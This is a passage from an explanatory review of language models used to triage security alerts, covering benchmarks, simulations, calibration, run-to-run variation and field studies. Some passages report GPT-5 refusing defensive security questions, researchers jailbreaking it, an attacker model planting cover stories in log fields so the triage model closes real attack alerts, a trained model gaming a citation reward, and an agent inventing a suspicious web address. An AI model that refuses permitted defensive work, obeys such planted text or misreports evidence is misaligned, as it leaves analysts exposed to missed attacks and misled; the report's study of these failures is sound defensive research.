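Tsegai and colleagues responded by building AIDA, a system that divides the work among four parts. The Strategist plans up to five searches and proposes a verdict with supporting evidence. The Executor, which is ordinary code, runs the searches and records whether each one succeeded, found nothing or failed. The Adversary receives the evidence and the proposed verdict, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for errors and gaps. The Judge closes the alert, escalates it or asks for another round, up to a limit of three. To close an alert, the Judge needs either a positive sign that the activity is harmless or a search thorough enough to justify closing it.

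In one example, the alert was a successful login to a mail account. The Strategist found seven logins from one address within three minutes and proposed escalating the alert. The Adversary objected that the address was internal, that no login had failed, and that mail programs often reconnect. The Judge correctly closed the alert. However, an intruder who already controlled that internal machine and had the password could leave the same seven log entries, so the reasoning is sound only if such intruders are rare or can be detected elsewhere.

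With GPT-4.1, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated 12 harmless ones to analysts. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 10.8% for Direct-Prompt. The higher rate is hardly a drawback, because a perfect system would have escalated 18.0%. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents.

The debate between the parts does not explain the drop in missed attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time to close a harmless alert, so none of these reversals prevented a missed attack. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist alone and the full system each missed four. The full system had one false alarm to the Strategist's five, but processed more than five times as much text.

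Most of the improvement must therefore come from how the Strategist works, and its instructions are a likely reason. They describe closing an alert as the higher-stakes decision, tell the model to try other searches when one finds nothing, and note that for alerts about scanning, the content of the alert may be the only evidence. Tsegai and colleagues tuned these instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording. They do not report how Direct-Prompt performs with the same instructions, so a better prompt might achieve much of the gain at a fraction of the cost.

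AIDA's performance also depends heavily on the model it uses. With the small open model Qwen3.5 9B, it missed 4 of the 54 attack alerts, the same number as with GPT-4.1. With Llama 3.1 8B it missed 49, and with the much larger GPT-OSS 120B it missed 21. With Gemma4 31B it missed none, but more than a third of its escalations were false alarms.

### Nearly all the attack alerts are of two kinds

Of the 225 attack alerts, 126 come from a search for hidden web directories and 94 from a scan for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites. Both are reconnaissance, the stage in which an intruder looks for a way in. Two detection rules for web server errors raised all 220 of these alerts, and neither raised any harmless alerts in the test.

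A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed everything else would miss 5 attack alerts and raise no false alarms. Its F1 would be 0.989, higher than AIDA's 0.958. Nobody could have known this without the labels, and on most real networks web errors are often harmless. But the comparison means a high score on this test requires little more than treating web errors as suspicious, which the Strategist's instructions encourage.

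The other five alerts, three about scans of other services and two about administrator rights, better show the danger of closing alerts. AIDA closed four of them, including one of the two about administrator rights. The published counts imply that Direct-Prompt also caught only one of the five, so AIDA raised the number of reconnaissance alerts caught from 133 to 217 but caught no more of the others. Five alerts are too few to estimate a rate, as Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge, and some may be impossible to judge from the logs. AIDA missed all three attack alerts in the test whose log lines differ from harmless ones only in the time and process number.

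AIDA's results were more encouraging on a second recording, which includes a malicious program placed on a web server, password cracking, commands run remotely and data theft. AIDA found 19 of the 20 attack alerts, with 2 false alarms, and the one it missed was again web scanning. The paper does not report how many of the 20 came from each step of the attack. The five simpler approaches were not tested on this recording, so the result cannot show how much AIDA's design helped.

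### When the evidence comes with the alert

A model makes far fewer mistakes when it does not have to find the evidence. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, present SIABench, a benchmark from March 2026 with 135 network alerts, 55 of them real. Each alert comes with a recording of about 10,000 network packets, which the model can examine with command-line tools. The alerts come from two public datasets:

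| Model | Accuracy, first dataset (100 alerts) | Accuracy, second dataset (35 alerts) | Real attacks missed (of 55) | False alerts escalated (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 97.1% | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 88.6% | 1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 89% | 85.7% | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 51.4% | 8 | 34 |

The second dataset has only five real attacks, and every model missed one of them. GPT-4o-mini tends to treat alerts as genuine, so it would filter out few false alarms but would not be especially dangerous.

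These scores are much better than those on ALERT-BENCH, but the models had an easier task. Someone had already selected the right few minutes of traffic, which removes the problem of empty searches. The first dataset also keeps harmless and malicious traffic in separate recordings, so a model could answer correctly by deciding whether anything in the recording looks like an attack, without working out whether the particular alert is correct. On a company network, the same recording can contain both the traffic behind a false alarm and the traffic of a real intruder.

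The two best models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also newer than GPT-4.1, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of supplying the evidence. GPT-5 refused some of the benchmark's defensive security questions as violations of its usage policy. Jajodia and colleagues got past these refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's safeguards, but a team could hardly rely on that in daily use.

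A model that triages alerts well may still investigate incidents poorly. In a separate part of the benchmark, the models had to answer several questions about each of 25 incidents. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered every question correctly for only 8 of them.

### Counting the attacks that disappear

AIDA was right about 99.3% of the alerts it closed, but this kind of figure, like accuracy, looks good whenever attacks are rare. The share of attack alerts closed is more informative, but it does not show whether an attack went unnoticed, because one attack can raise several alerts.

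Canale (November 2026) counts lost attack cases. A case is lost if the detectors raised at least one alert about it and none remains open after triage. If the detectors raise four alerts about an attack and the model closes three, the case is not lost, but it would be if the model closed the only alert.

In the main experiment, set in Canale's simulated company, the detectors found 39 of 73 attacks and raised 32.7 false alarms a day. He tested two language models, Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For each alert, the model received up to 25 events and background such as the person's role, usual hours and whether they were on call.

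| Triage | False alarms a day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attack cases lost (of 39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | none | 0 |
| Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 |
| Flash-Lite, with limits on closing | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 |
| Gemini 4, severe alerts go straight to analysts | 2.0 | 22 of 59 | 9 |
| Gemini 4 as an agent with search tools | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 |

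Used alone, each model removed about 90% of the false alarms, but one missed 12 of the 39 attacks and the other missed 17. The number of attack alerts closed and the number of attacks missed also do not always change together. Sending severe alerts straight to analysts barely changed the number of attack alerts closed (22 instead of 21) but reduced the number of attacks missed by three.

At a more realistic rate of one detected attack a month, with the same error rates, Gemini 4 would spare analysts about 10,700 false alarms a year but dismiss about four of the twelve attacks, which few security teams would accept.

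Removing the background tables of roles, hours and devices lowered Flash-Lite's recall over all 73 attacks from 0.30 to 0.21 and left the number of false alarms unchanged. A company with incomplete records of its staff and machines should therefore expect worse results.

### Deciding first what the model may close

Canale then built a pipeline in which fixed rules limit the model's authority:

1. Rare and severe signals, such as a program breaking out of its isolated environment, go straight to analysts.
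2. The detectors give every other alert a risk score between 0 and 1. Alerts with a score of 0.9 or more also go to analysts, without a call to the model.
3. Gemini 4 judges the rest. It can close an alert only with the verdict "benign" and a stated confidence of at least 0.9.
4. Everything else goes to analysts.

Over three simulated periods, the detectors in this pipeline found 127 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of what the language model, Gemini 4, decided, and the other 25 reached them only if it kept the alert open. Gemini 4 kept all 25 open and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. With only 25 cases, this result is still consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 11%. On three new periods, generated after the design was final, the model closed the alerts for 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its decision.

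Overall, the model lost 4 of the 48 attacks that it could have lost, or 1.6% of the 255 that the detectors found. It lost 2 of the 30 detected attacks of held-out types and 2 of the 225 of familiar types. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that the loss rate may be higher for new kinds of attack.

The limits explain only part of the improvement. When Canale removed the conditions on risk and confidence for the first three periods, Gemini 4 lost four attacks, and there were 2.5 fewer false alarms a day. The detectors that supplied the alerts had a larger effect. In one period, the pipeline with Gemini 4 found 37% of all attacks with alerts from simple fusion and 67% with alerts from tuned graph fusion, with the same number of false alarms. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained attack events in the first three periods, but each of those attacks had another alert left because graph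 fusion raises alerts on everything an attack touches.

This protection depends on redundancy, which a real company with less complete logs may not have. If an attack raises only one alert, with a moderate risk score, detecting it depends entirely on the model.

Intruders can also try to influence the verdict. In a separate experiment with the models behind simpler fusion, Canale had another model write text into fields that an attacker controls, such as a program's name or the reason given for emergency access. Direct orders to the triage model rarely worked, but cover stories did. One successful text described a debugging program as authorised for an urgent repair. Flash-Lite closed 19 of 46 attack cases without such text, and the attacker got it to close 15 of the other 27 within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 without it and 4 more after one attempt.

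The attacker received the verdict after each attempt, which a real intruder usually would not. It failed to hide any of the seven attacks it tried against the complete pipeline. In two of them, it got Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert, but each of those attacks also raised another alert that it could not influence.

### Training a small model for triage

Some organisations cannot send their logs to an outside company, so Canale also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run locally. He trained it on labelled alerts that excluded the ten held-out attack types, then tested it on alerts from both familiar and held-out types. He also trained some versions with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training makes those with the highest reward more likely.

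| Version | Familiar attack alerts closed | Held-out attack alerts closed | False alarms closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over the labelled alerts | 11% | 36% | 89% |
| Two passes | 2% | 13% | 89% |
| One pass, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 14–34% | 43–86% | 94–99% |

Every reinforcement learning run made the model close more attack alerts of both kinds. A second pass over the labelled examples made it close fewer, without reducing the share of false alarms it closed.

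The reward may explain the difference. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack alert. Sending an alert to an analyst earned 0.5 if it was an attack and nothing otherwise. If p is the probability that an alert belongs to an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2p on average and sending it on earns 0.5p. Closing therefore earns more on average whenever p is below 0.4, even for an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack, which an analyst would not close.

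Canale tested the explanation by raising the penalty for closing an attack alert from 1 to 5, which lowers the break-even point to about 0.15. The share of held-out attack alerts that the model closed fell from 57% to 43% in one run but rose from 68% to 70% in another. The cause remains uncertain, partly because only a small share of the training examples changed the model.

The held-out result also rests mainly on one kind of attack, since 56 of the 83 held-out alerts involve emergency access without an emergency. Reinforcement learning helped when the training data included all attack types, lowering the share of attack alerts closed from 27% to 16%. When Canale replaced Gemini 4 in the limited pipeline with the models trained on all attack types, the one without reinforcement learning lost 15 of the 25 exposed attacks and the one with it lost 4. The two-pass model lost none, even though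 it had trained without the held-out types. But it left 10.2 false alarms a day, compared with 5.8 for Gemini 4. A team that trains its own triage model would need to check it on attack types missing from the training data, and repeat the training several times before trusting the result.

### Limited use or none

One argument against letting a model close alerts is that no result in these studies comes close to showing that it would rarely close the most serious ones. ALERT-BENCH has two alerts about an intruder gaining administrator rights, and AIDA closed one of them. A team can also remove many false alarms without a model. In the default version of Canale's simulation, tuning the rules and combining their signals left 11 false alarms a day. A model that isn't allowed to close alerts can still be useful, for example by collecting evidence or sorting the queue so that analysts start with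 the most suspicious alerts.

A team that uses a model only to sort alerts can still miss attacks, because alerts at the bottom of the queue are effectively closed if analysts never reach them. Teams without a model have the same problem. *CORTEX* mentions the break-in at the American retailer Target, where staff overlooked important warnings among too many alerts. A team that has time for only 60% of its alerts, and reviews them in no useful order, misses about 40% of the attack alerts, about the same share as Direct-Prompt missed.

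The strongest evidence for limited use comes from the pipeline that applies fixed rules first. At a company whose detectors find one attack a month, the pipeline's error rates would mean about 4,800 fewer false alarms a year and one real attack wrongly dismissed about every five years. That would be a good trade for most teams, but the error rates come from a simulation with unusually complete logs.

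Whether to let a model close alerts therefore depends on how the team handles them now. If analysts already read every alert carefully, the team would gain little and take on a new risk. A team that leaves thousands unread could reasonably let a model close routine ones, provided that severe alerts always reach a person and the model never closes an alert because a search returned no results.

Even routine alerts should be checked against the facts of each case rather than closed by a blanket rule. In ALERT-BENCH, a program could have closed all 433 alerts about successful mail logins without missing an attack, but on another network such an alert could be the only trace of a stolen password.

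## Are its answers stable, and does its confidence mean anything?

A language model can give a different verdict when it judges the same alert again, and its stated confidence is a poor guide to whether the verdict is right. In Canale's simulation, Gemini 4 closed 170 alerts with a stated confidence of at least 0.9, and 109 of them contained attack events. Some models also fail to return an answer that a program can read, and average scores can hide these failures.

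### The same alert judged twice

A model writes one token at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it picks each one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, so the same alert should always produce the same verdict.

Canale ran Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite twice on 169 alerts at temperature 0, and all 169 verdicts matched. With that sample size, the true share of changing verdicts could still be as high as about 2%. Gemini 4, which reasons before it answers, gave different answers at the same setting. It kept one attack's only alert open during the pipeline test but closed it when Canale scored the alert again. He therefore describes "no attack lost" as a result of the runs he made rather than a guarantee.

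The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

A server processes requests from many users together in batches. The size of the batch affects how the graphics card divides up its sums, and therefore the order of the additions. The same alert can get slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times, even though the server would produce identical output for an identical batch.

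This usually makes no difference, because one token is far more probable than the rest, but it matters when two are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two runs chose different words. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, everything the model writes afterwards builds on a different text.

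Longer reasoning has more tokens at which such ties can occur. If one token in 10,000 were close enough to flip, an answer of 100 tokens would change about 1% of the time and one of 5,000 tokens about 39% of the time. Many of these changes would not affect the verdict, but some would. This may be why Gemini 4 varied and Flash-Lite did not, although Canale did not test the cause.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on mathematics and programming problems by running four models at temperature 0 in 12 set-ups that differed in batch size and in the type and number of graphics cards. On a set of competition problems, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for the two models that do not reason at length. On a larger set of 500 problems, the reasoning model's standard deviation was 1 point. Individual answers can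 therefore change from run to run even when the average over many cases is stable.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the unpredictable timing of parallel calculations, whereas Thinking Machines Lab argues that timing plays no part when a typical language model produces text. Yuan and colleagues changed the batch size and the hardware in their experiments, which would alter the results under either explanation, so the experiments do not settle the disagreement.

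A team that runs its own model can remove most of the variation. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, calculating with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers nearly eliminated it. The team can also use software that adds numbers in the same order at every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for this method, down from 62% in an earlier version by Thinking Machines Lab. A team that uses a commercial service usually has neither option and can only store each answer to check later why the model closed an alert.

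Repeatable answers can still be wrong. Flash-Lite closed about half of the attack alerts in Canale's main experiment, and asking it again would probably not have caught any of them. With a less stable model, a team could ask three times and escalate the alert if the model recommends it even once. If the model closed a given attack alert 30% of the time and each answer were independent, all three answers would close it only 2.7% of the time. The gain would probably be smaller, because the model gets the same evidence each time and is likely to repeat its mistakes.

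### When the model changes without notice

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that a provider can also update a model's weights, safety rules or servers while customers keep using the same address. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested 189 LLM services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months, using cheap requests for the probabilities of a single token to look for sudden shifts. It counted a shift as a change only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above the service's usual variation, and concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive.

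Such a change can make a threshold meaningless. Suppose a program closes alerts that the model labels harmless with a confidence of at least 0.9. The old version of the model labels a group of alerts harmless with a confidence of 0.85, so they all go to analysts. The new version gives the same alerts the same label with a confidence of 0.92, so the program closes them all. If 200 of these alerts arrive each month and one in ten belongs to an attack, the program now closes 20 attack alerts a month, even though the rule is the same and the model's verdicts are as accurate as before.

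*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple way to notice this. The team keeps a fixed set of test cases and measures the share for which the outcome differs between two versions:

D = share of cases x for which g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)

Here g(x) is the outcome the system chooses for case x, such as "close" or "escalate". If 20 of 500 saved alerts get a different outcome, D is 0.04. D counts improvements and new mistakes the same way, so someone has to review the 20 alerts. D also has to be compared with the variation between runs of the same version. If rerunning the old version changes 15 of the 500 outcomes, a difference of 20 after the update is weak evidence that the update had any effect.

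### Answers that a program cannot use

An automated system needs the verdict in a fixed format. In *From Noise to Signal*, each model had to return five fields, including a classification, a severity grade from 0 to 5 and a confidence. A program rejected answers with missing fields, out-of-range values or a classification that contradicted the grade. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B passed this check on all 75 scenarios. GPT-OSS 20B did not, so the researchers ran it twice more with identical settings at temperature 0. The counts of correct answers below are calculated from the published rates.

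| GPT-OSS run | Valid answers (of 75) | Correct answers | Correct share of valid answers | Correct share of all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 21 | 95.5% | 28.0% |
| 2 | 29 | 26 | 89.7% | 34.7% |
| 3 | 29 | 25 | 86.2% | 33.3% |

The first run looks best if invalid answers are excluded and worst if they count as failures. Its F1 is 0.97 on the valid answers but 0.48 on all scenarios. This run's published accuracy of 53.3% lies between the two shares in the table because missing answers on normal scenarios counted as correct.

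Leaving out invalid answers can also make the test easier. In the first run, GPT-OSS gave a valid answer for 12 of the 31 clear anomalies but only 5 of the 20 borderline ones, so the score of 0.97 comes from a sample with fewer hard cases.

*From Noise to Signal* does not identify the cause of GPT-OSS's low score. One possible cause is the limit of 300 tokens per answer, since GPT-OSS writes out its reasoning first and may have run out of space. Canale found that Qwen3-4B, before fine-tuning, ran out of space on 62% of alerts with a limit of 320 tokens because it listed every piece of evidence. With 1,024 tokens, only 0.3% of its answers were invalid. If the same is true of GPT-OSS, its low score reflects the token limit more than the model's ability.

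A team has to decide how to handle alerts for which the model gives no valid answer. In the first GPT-OSS run, this happened in 53 of the 75 scenarios, including 34 anomalies. Treating a missing answer as "normal" would have dismissed those 34 anomalies. Sending all unanswered cases to analysts is safer, but they would have had to review all 53.

### What a stated confidence is worth

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the verdicts it gives with a confidence of 0.9, about 90% should be correct. The Brier score measures how far probabilities are from what actually happened. For N alerts, where pᵢ is the stated probability that alert i is an attack and yᵢ is 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise:

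Brier score = [(p₁ − y₁)² + … + (p_N − y_N)²] / N

Zero is perfect, and lower is better. Here is an invented example with four alerts:

| Stated probability of attack | What it was | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Attack | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | Harmless | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | Attack | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | Harmless | 0.01 |

The Brier score is 0.87/4, or about 0.22. Nearly all of it comes from the third alert, an attack that the model rated harmless with high confidence. A program that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25.

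Canale reports Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.18 for the confidence stated by his two commercial models, so one of them did no better than a program that always answers 0.5. The risk scores from his detectors got 0.24 with simple fusion and 0.10 with tuned graph fusion. However, a Brier score also depends on the share of alerts that are real attacks. If that share is q, always answering q scores q(1 − q). In one of Canale's runs, about 90% of the alerts from tuned graph fusion were real, so a constant answer of 0.9 would score 0.09. The low score for tuned graph fusion may therefore reflect fewer false alarms among its alerts rather than more informative probabilities.

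Gemini 4's closures show the same dependence. In the pipeline that limits what the model may close, it closed 61 of the 87 harmless alerts it judged and 109 of the 395 that contained attack events, always with a stated confidence of at least 0.9. Only 36% of the alerts it closed were harmless, although some of the others may concern people or machines that an attack merely touched.

The test also had an extremely high share of attack alerts. If only one alert in a hundred were an attack and the error rates stayed the same, 99.6% of the closures would be correct. A confidence of 0.9, far too high in the test, would then be too low. Because calibration depends on the share of attacks, a team has to check it on its own alerts.

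Canale's fine-tuned models gave a confidence of 0.9 on every answer. Their training examples all contained that value, so the models learned to copy it. As a result, the rule that allowed an alert to be closed only at a confidence of 0.9 or above did not block any closures. In the same pipeline, the model trained for one pass over the training data closed 354 alerts, of which only 83 were harmless.

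Canale suggests leaving confidence out of the training examples and calculating it from the probability the model assigns to its verdict. He did not test this. In outline, a program would read the probabilities of "benign" and "malicious" when the model writes its verdict. The team would then take alerts with known outcomes that were not used in training, group them by this probability and count the attacks in each group. If 12 of the 400 alerts in the group with the highest probability of "benign" were attacks, the measured risk that closing such an alert would miss an attack is 3%, whatever confidence the model states in its answer.

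*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that these probabilities also vary slightly between runs, so alerts close to a threshold can still cross it. The text a reasoning model writes before its verdict may already determine that verdict, which would push the probability close to 1 even when another run would have reached the opposite conclusion. The measured risk applies only to attacks like those in the sample. Canale's one-pass model closed alerts on held-out attack types about three times as often as alerts on familiar ones, so a calibration based on familiar attacks would have greatly underestimated the risk of closing alerts on new ones.

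### Disturbed logs

Real logs have missing lines, altered messages and wrong labels. Li and colleagues tested a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with structural, semantic and label noise, each at 5%, 15% and 25%. F1 stayed high throughout. Structural noise lowered it least, and the difference from the other two kinds was largest at the higher noise levels.

They summarise the effect in a score that compares F1 with and without noise:

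noise score = 100 × (1 − |F1 clean − F1 noisy| / F1 clean)

Averaged over the noise settings, the LoRA-tuned model scores 99.92, so it lost less than 0.1% of its F1, while BART lost about 9%. Prompting with step-by-step reasoning scores 100 despite an average F1 of only 0.61, because the score measures only how much F1 changes. Prompting also has an advantage here because it doesn't train the model on the labels, so wrong labels can't harm it.

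A loss below 0.1% with up to a quarter of the data disturbed is surprisingly small. The model may be robust, or faults in these three logs may be so easy to recognise that plenty of clues remain. Li and colleagues do not describe how they produced the noise, so it is hard to tell how closely it resembles the noise in a working system.

Missing information about people and machines is a more realistic problem for a security team. Canale randomly deleted the identifiers that link events across systems. Simple fusion kept its recall with 30% of the identifiers gone, but its false alarms rose from 31 to 38 a day. False alarms from the detectors that profile normal behaviour rose from 318 to 512 a day. Without the list of which device belongs to whom, fusion raised 64% more false alarms. These false alarms all occur before the language model receives an alert, and they add to the harmless alerts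 it has to judge.

### Do the explanations match the decision?

Many models explain their verdicts, and an analyst may rely on the explanation to decide whether to look further. The explanation should cite evidence that exists in the log, and that evidence should be what led the model to its verdict. Researchers call the second property faithfulness. Ma and colleagues list both properties among the open problems in log analysis with language models.

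A program can easily check that the evidence exists by looking up each cited event. Neither commercial model in Canale's study cited an event that was missing from the alert. When the alert concerned a real attack, 56% of the events Flash-Lite cited and 68% of those Gemini 4 cited were part of the attack.

Correct citations did not ensure correct verdicts. After reinforcement learning, 99% of the events that the small Qwen model cited on attack alerts belonged to the attack, but it closed 16% of these alerts. Its reward included separate points for citing the attack's events, so it could improve its citations without improving its decisions. Its written summaries helped little because they repeated a stock sentence from the training examples.

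A researcher can test whether a model's explanation is faithful by removing the events it cites and asking for a new verdict. Suppose a model flags the sshd session from the start of this report, citing two failed passwords before the successful login. If it still flags the session without those failures, they were not necessary for the verdict, and the model may have reacted to the word "root" instead. The test requires a model that gives the same output for the same input, or several runs on each version of the session, because otherwise a changed verdict could be due to chance.

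*NLLog* tested the faithfulness of its explanations on HDFS and BGL, but not yet on its security alerts. It also did not measure whether the explanations help analysts or save them time. An unfaithful explanation could make a wrong decision to close an alert look well founded. Explanations can still expose a model's weaknesses. Anand and colleagues used them to discover how heavily false alarms depended on suspicious names.

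Attackers write part of the text that the model reads, and experiments, including Canale's, have shown that this text can influence its verdicts. An explanation can therefore cite real events and accurately reflect the model's reasoning, but still depend on text that the intruder wrote to influence the verdict.

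## What has been measured in real operations?

Field evidence on language models in security operations is scarce. A survey from May 2026 lists two production studies, and neither measured how many attacks the model found or missed. In later field work at a university, analysts reused most of a model's draft reports and estimated that it saved them time, but nobody checked independently for missed attacks. In a controlled trial, when an AI assistant wrongly judged a malicious email harmless, analysts using it missed the email almost three times as often as analysts working without it.

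### Two production studies out of twenty

Ndichu and colleagues graded the kind of evidence offered by 87 studies of AI for handling alerts. The "production" grade covers trials with working analysts, production results from vendors or preprints, and measurements on a real SOC's data. The "benchmark" grade covers tests on public data and simulations with explicit attack scenarios. The "preliminary" grade covers studies with small or synthetic data, simplified simulations, or no numerical results.

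| Use of AI | Production | Benchmark | Preliminary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering alerts | 5 | 6 | 0 | 11 |
| Triage and ranking | 2 | 19 | 5 | 26 |
| Linking related alerts | 0 | 29 | 1 | 30 |
| Generative AI and language models | 2 | 11 | 7 | 20 |
| All | 9 | 65 | 13 | 87 |

The language-model row includes DeepLog, which uses an older kind of network. The survey leaves out work that only improves detection before an alert, so its count does not cover all field tests of log detectors.

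In one of the two production studies, Singh and colleagues analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked GPT-4 over ten months. The largest group (31%) was about understanding or writing commands. The researchers recorded what analysts used the model for, but not whether its answers were right. In the other study, Microsoft tested its own product, Security Copilot, with 149 novice analysts and reported that it made them 25.9% faster and 7% more accurate. The participants knew whether they had the assistant, and nobody outside Microsoft has repeated the trial.

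Older methods have stronger field evidence than large language models. Six of the nine production studies are peer-reviewed trials with analysts, and none of the six used a large language model. DeepCASE, for example, uses a small neural network to group similar sequences of events, so that analysts can label a whole group at once. Its developers report that it cut analysts' workload by 90.5% on data that included real company alerts. Even this evidence is limited, because four of the nine production studies share authors with the survey.

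### A language model in a university SOC

The most detailed field account is *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026). Two doctoral students worked as tier-1 analysts at a large university for about 14 months and built an agent to help with the job. Given a ticket (the SOC's record of an alert), the agent checks outside addresses with reputation services, searches the SIEM for the internal machine involved, looks up the machine's owner and drafts a report. The agent has read-only access, and an analyst makes the final decision.

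Six experienced analysts used the agent voluntarily on 108 live tickets. They reused at least part of its text in 98 of them (91%) but kept its verdict in only 72 (67%). The table compares the agent's verdicts with those the analysts filed, using counts calculated from the published figures.

| Agent's verdict | Analyst: harmless | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
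| Harmless | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

Most disagreements arose because the agent was more cautious than the analysts. Of the 26 uncertain tickets that analysts closed as harmless, 15 involved a tunnelling service that students often run on their own devices. The analysts knew this, but none of the agent's tools contained that information.

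The agent called seven tickets malicious that the analysts called harmless. Banstola and colleagues consider only one of these a clear error. The alert had mentioned a malware sample as background, and the agent reported it as if it were on the machine. In another ticket, the agent invented a suspicious web address, which the analyst noticed only after asking where it had come from.

The analysts accepted all 38 of the agent's "harmless" verdicts. The agent may have been right every time, but nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so an attack that both the agent and the analyst missed would count as agreement. The 67% is therefore not an accuracy rate, and the study cannot provide a miss rate.

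Analysts used the agent on only three tickets in the first four weeks. They wanted to see the original results from each tool, so the researchers had the agent attach screenshots of the pages it consulted. In the last four weeks, analysts used it on 48% of the SOC's tickets. The model writes only text, so it cannot fake a screenshot, but a genuine screenshot can still show something irrelevant. For example, when the agent looked up the malware sample that was never on the machine, a screenshot of that lookup would have been genuine.

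The evidence on time is weaker. Banstola and colleagues estimate savings of 30% to 50% for the three most frequent users:

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the agent | Own estimate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for new problems |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for routine tickets, 20 to 30 for complex ones |

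Nobody timed the manual work, and the analysts chose which tickets to give the agent, so they may have picked easier ones. However, the timer kept running during interruptions, which inflated the times recorded with the agent. All three analysts said the agent saved them time, although this is not clear from A5's figures.

### Company alerts and military logs

*REFINE* describes a test on recorded rather than live alerts from a company's SOC. For each of four alert types, its developers tuned an agent's written instructions on 100 earlier alerts and tested it on 150 later ones. They accepted only instructions that led the agent to catch every tuning alert analysts had escalated. The table shows the results for the later alerts, calculated from the published averages over three runs.

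| Alert type | Alerts that analysts had escalated | Missed by the agent | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 | 0 | 34% of 84 |
| Suspicious programs on a computer | 60 | About 12 | 76% of 90 |
| Theft of password hashes | 19 | 0 | 47% of 131 |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 0 | 98% of 145 |

The agent had a perfect record on past alerts but missed a fifth of the later escalated alerts about suspicious programs. Where it missed none, it sometimes did so by leaving most harmless alerts open. The labels are the analysts' decisions, so if an analyst had wrongly dismissed an attack, the agent would be marked correct for dismissing it too.

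*Log anomaly detection in AIOps* (2026), from the University of Twente, concerns logs rather than alerts. The researchers trained LogBERT on normal Linux system logs and ran it locally for a military setting, where data could not leave the site. LogBERT flags a sequence if it wrongly predicts more than 10% of the hidden tokens. A 15-second window that overlaps the next one by 10 seconds gave the best compromise between detection and speed.

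The paper reports high accuracy in controlled experiments, and experts judged that the system reduced manual monitoring. Neither finding measures the number of attacks or false alarms in daily use. False alarms matter because the system makes so many decisions. It starts a new window every five seconds, or 17,280 windows a day for one continuous log. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that log alone would produce about 17 false alarms a day, although overlapping windows would often flag the same lines.

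### Surveys and vendors' figures

Surveys cover many more organisations but record what people say about their tools. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) describes a survey of 536 professionals by the training organisation SANS. Sixty-three percent reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, including false alarms and trouble spotting new threats.

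*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 people for the vendor Prophet Security. Of these, 40% said they already run AI in their SOC, and 72% of those users said it had cut investigation time by at least a quarter. But 46% of the teams that built their own AI tools had scrapped or replaced them. Prophet Security sells AI tools for SOCs, so it has an interest in the last two findings.

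*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), by another vendor, Intezer, counts about 73,000 alerts set off by AI tools among 16.9 million SOC alerts. The monthly number of these alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Coding agents open command shells, read stored credentials and create network tunnels, as an intruder might. According to the version in The Hacker News (2026), Intezer classified 94.1% of these alerts as noise, 5.8% as showing a genuine security risk, and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks. If these classifications are roughly right, a detector trained on logs from before a company adopted coding agents would encounter a new and fast-growing kind of harmless activity.

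### Login records from Los Alamos

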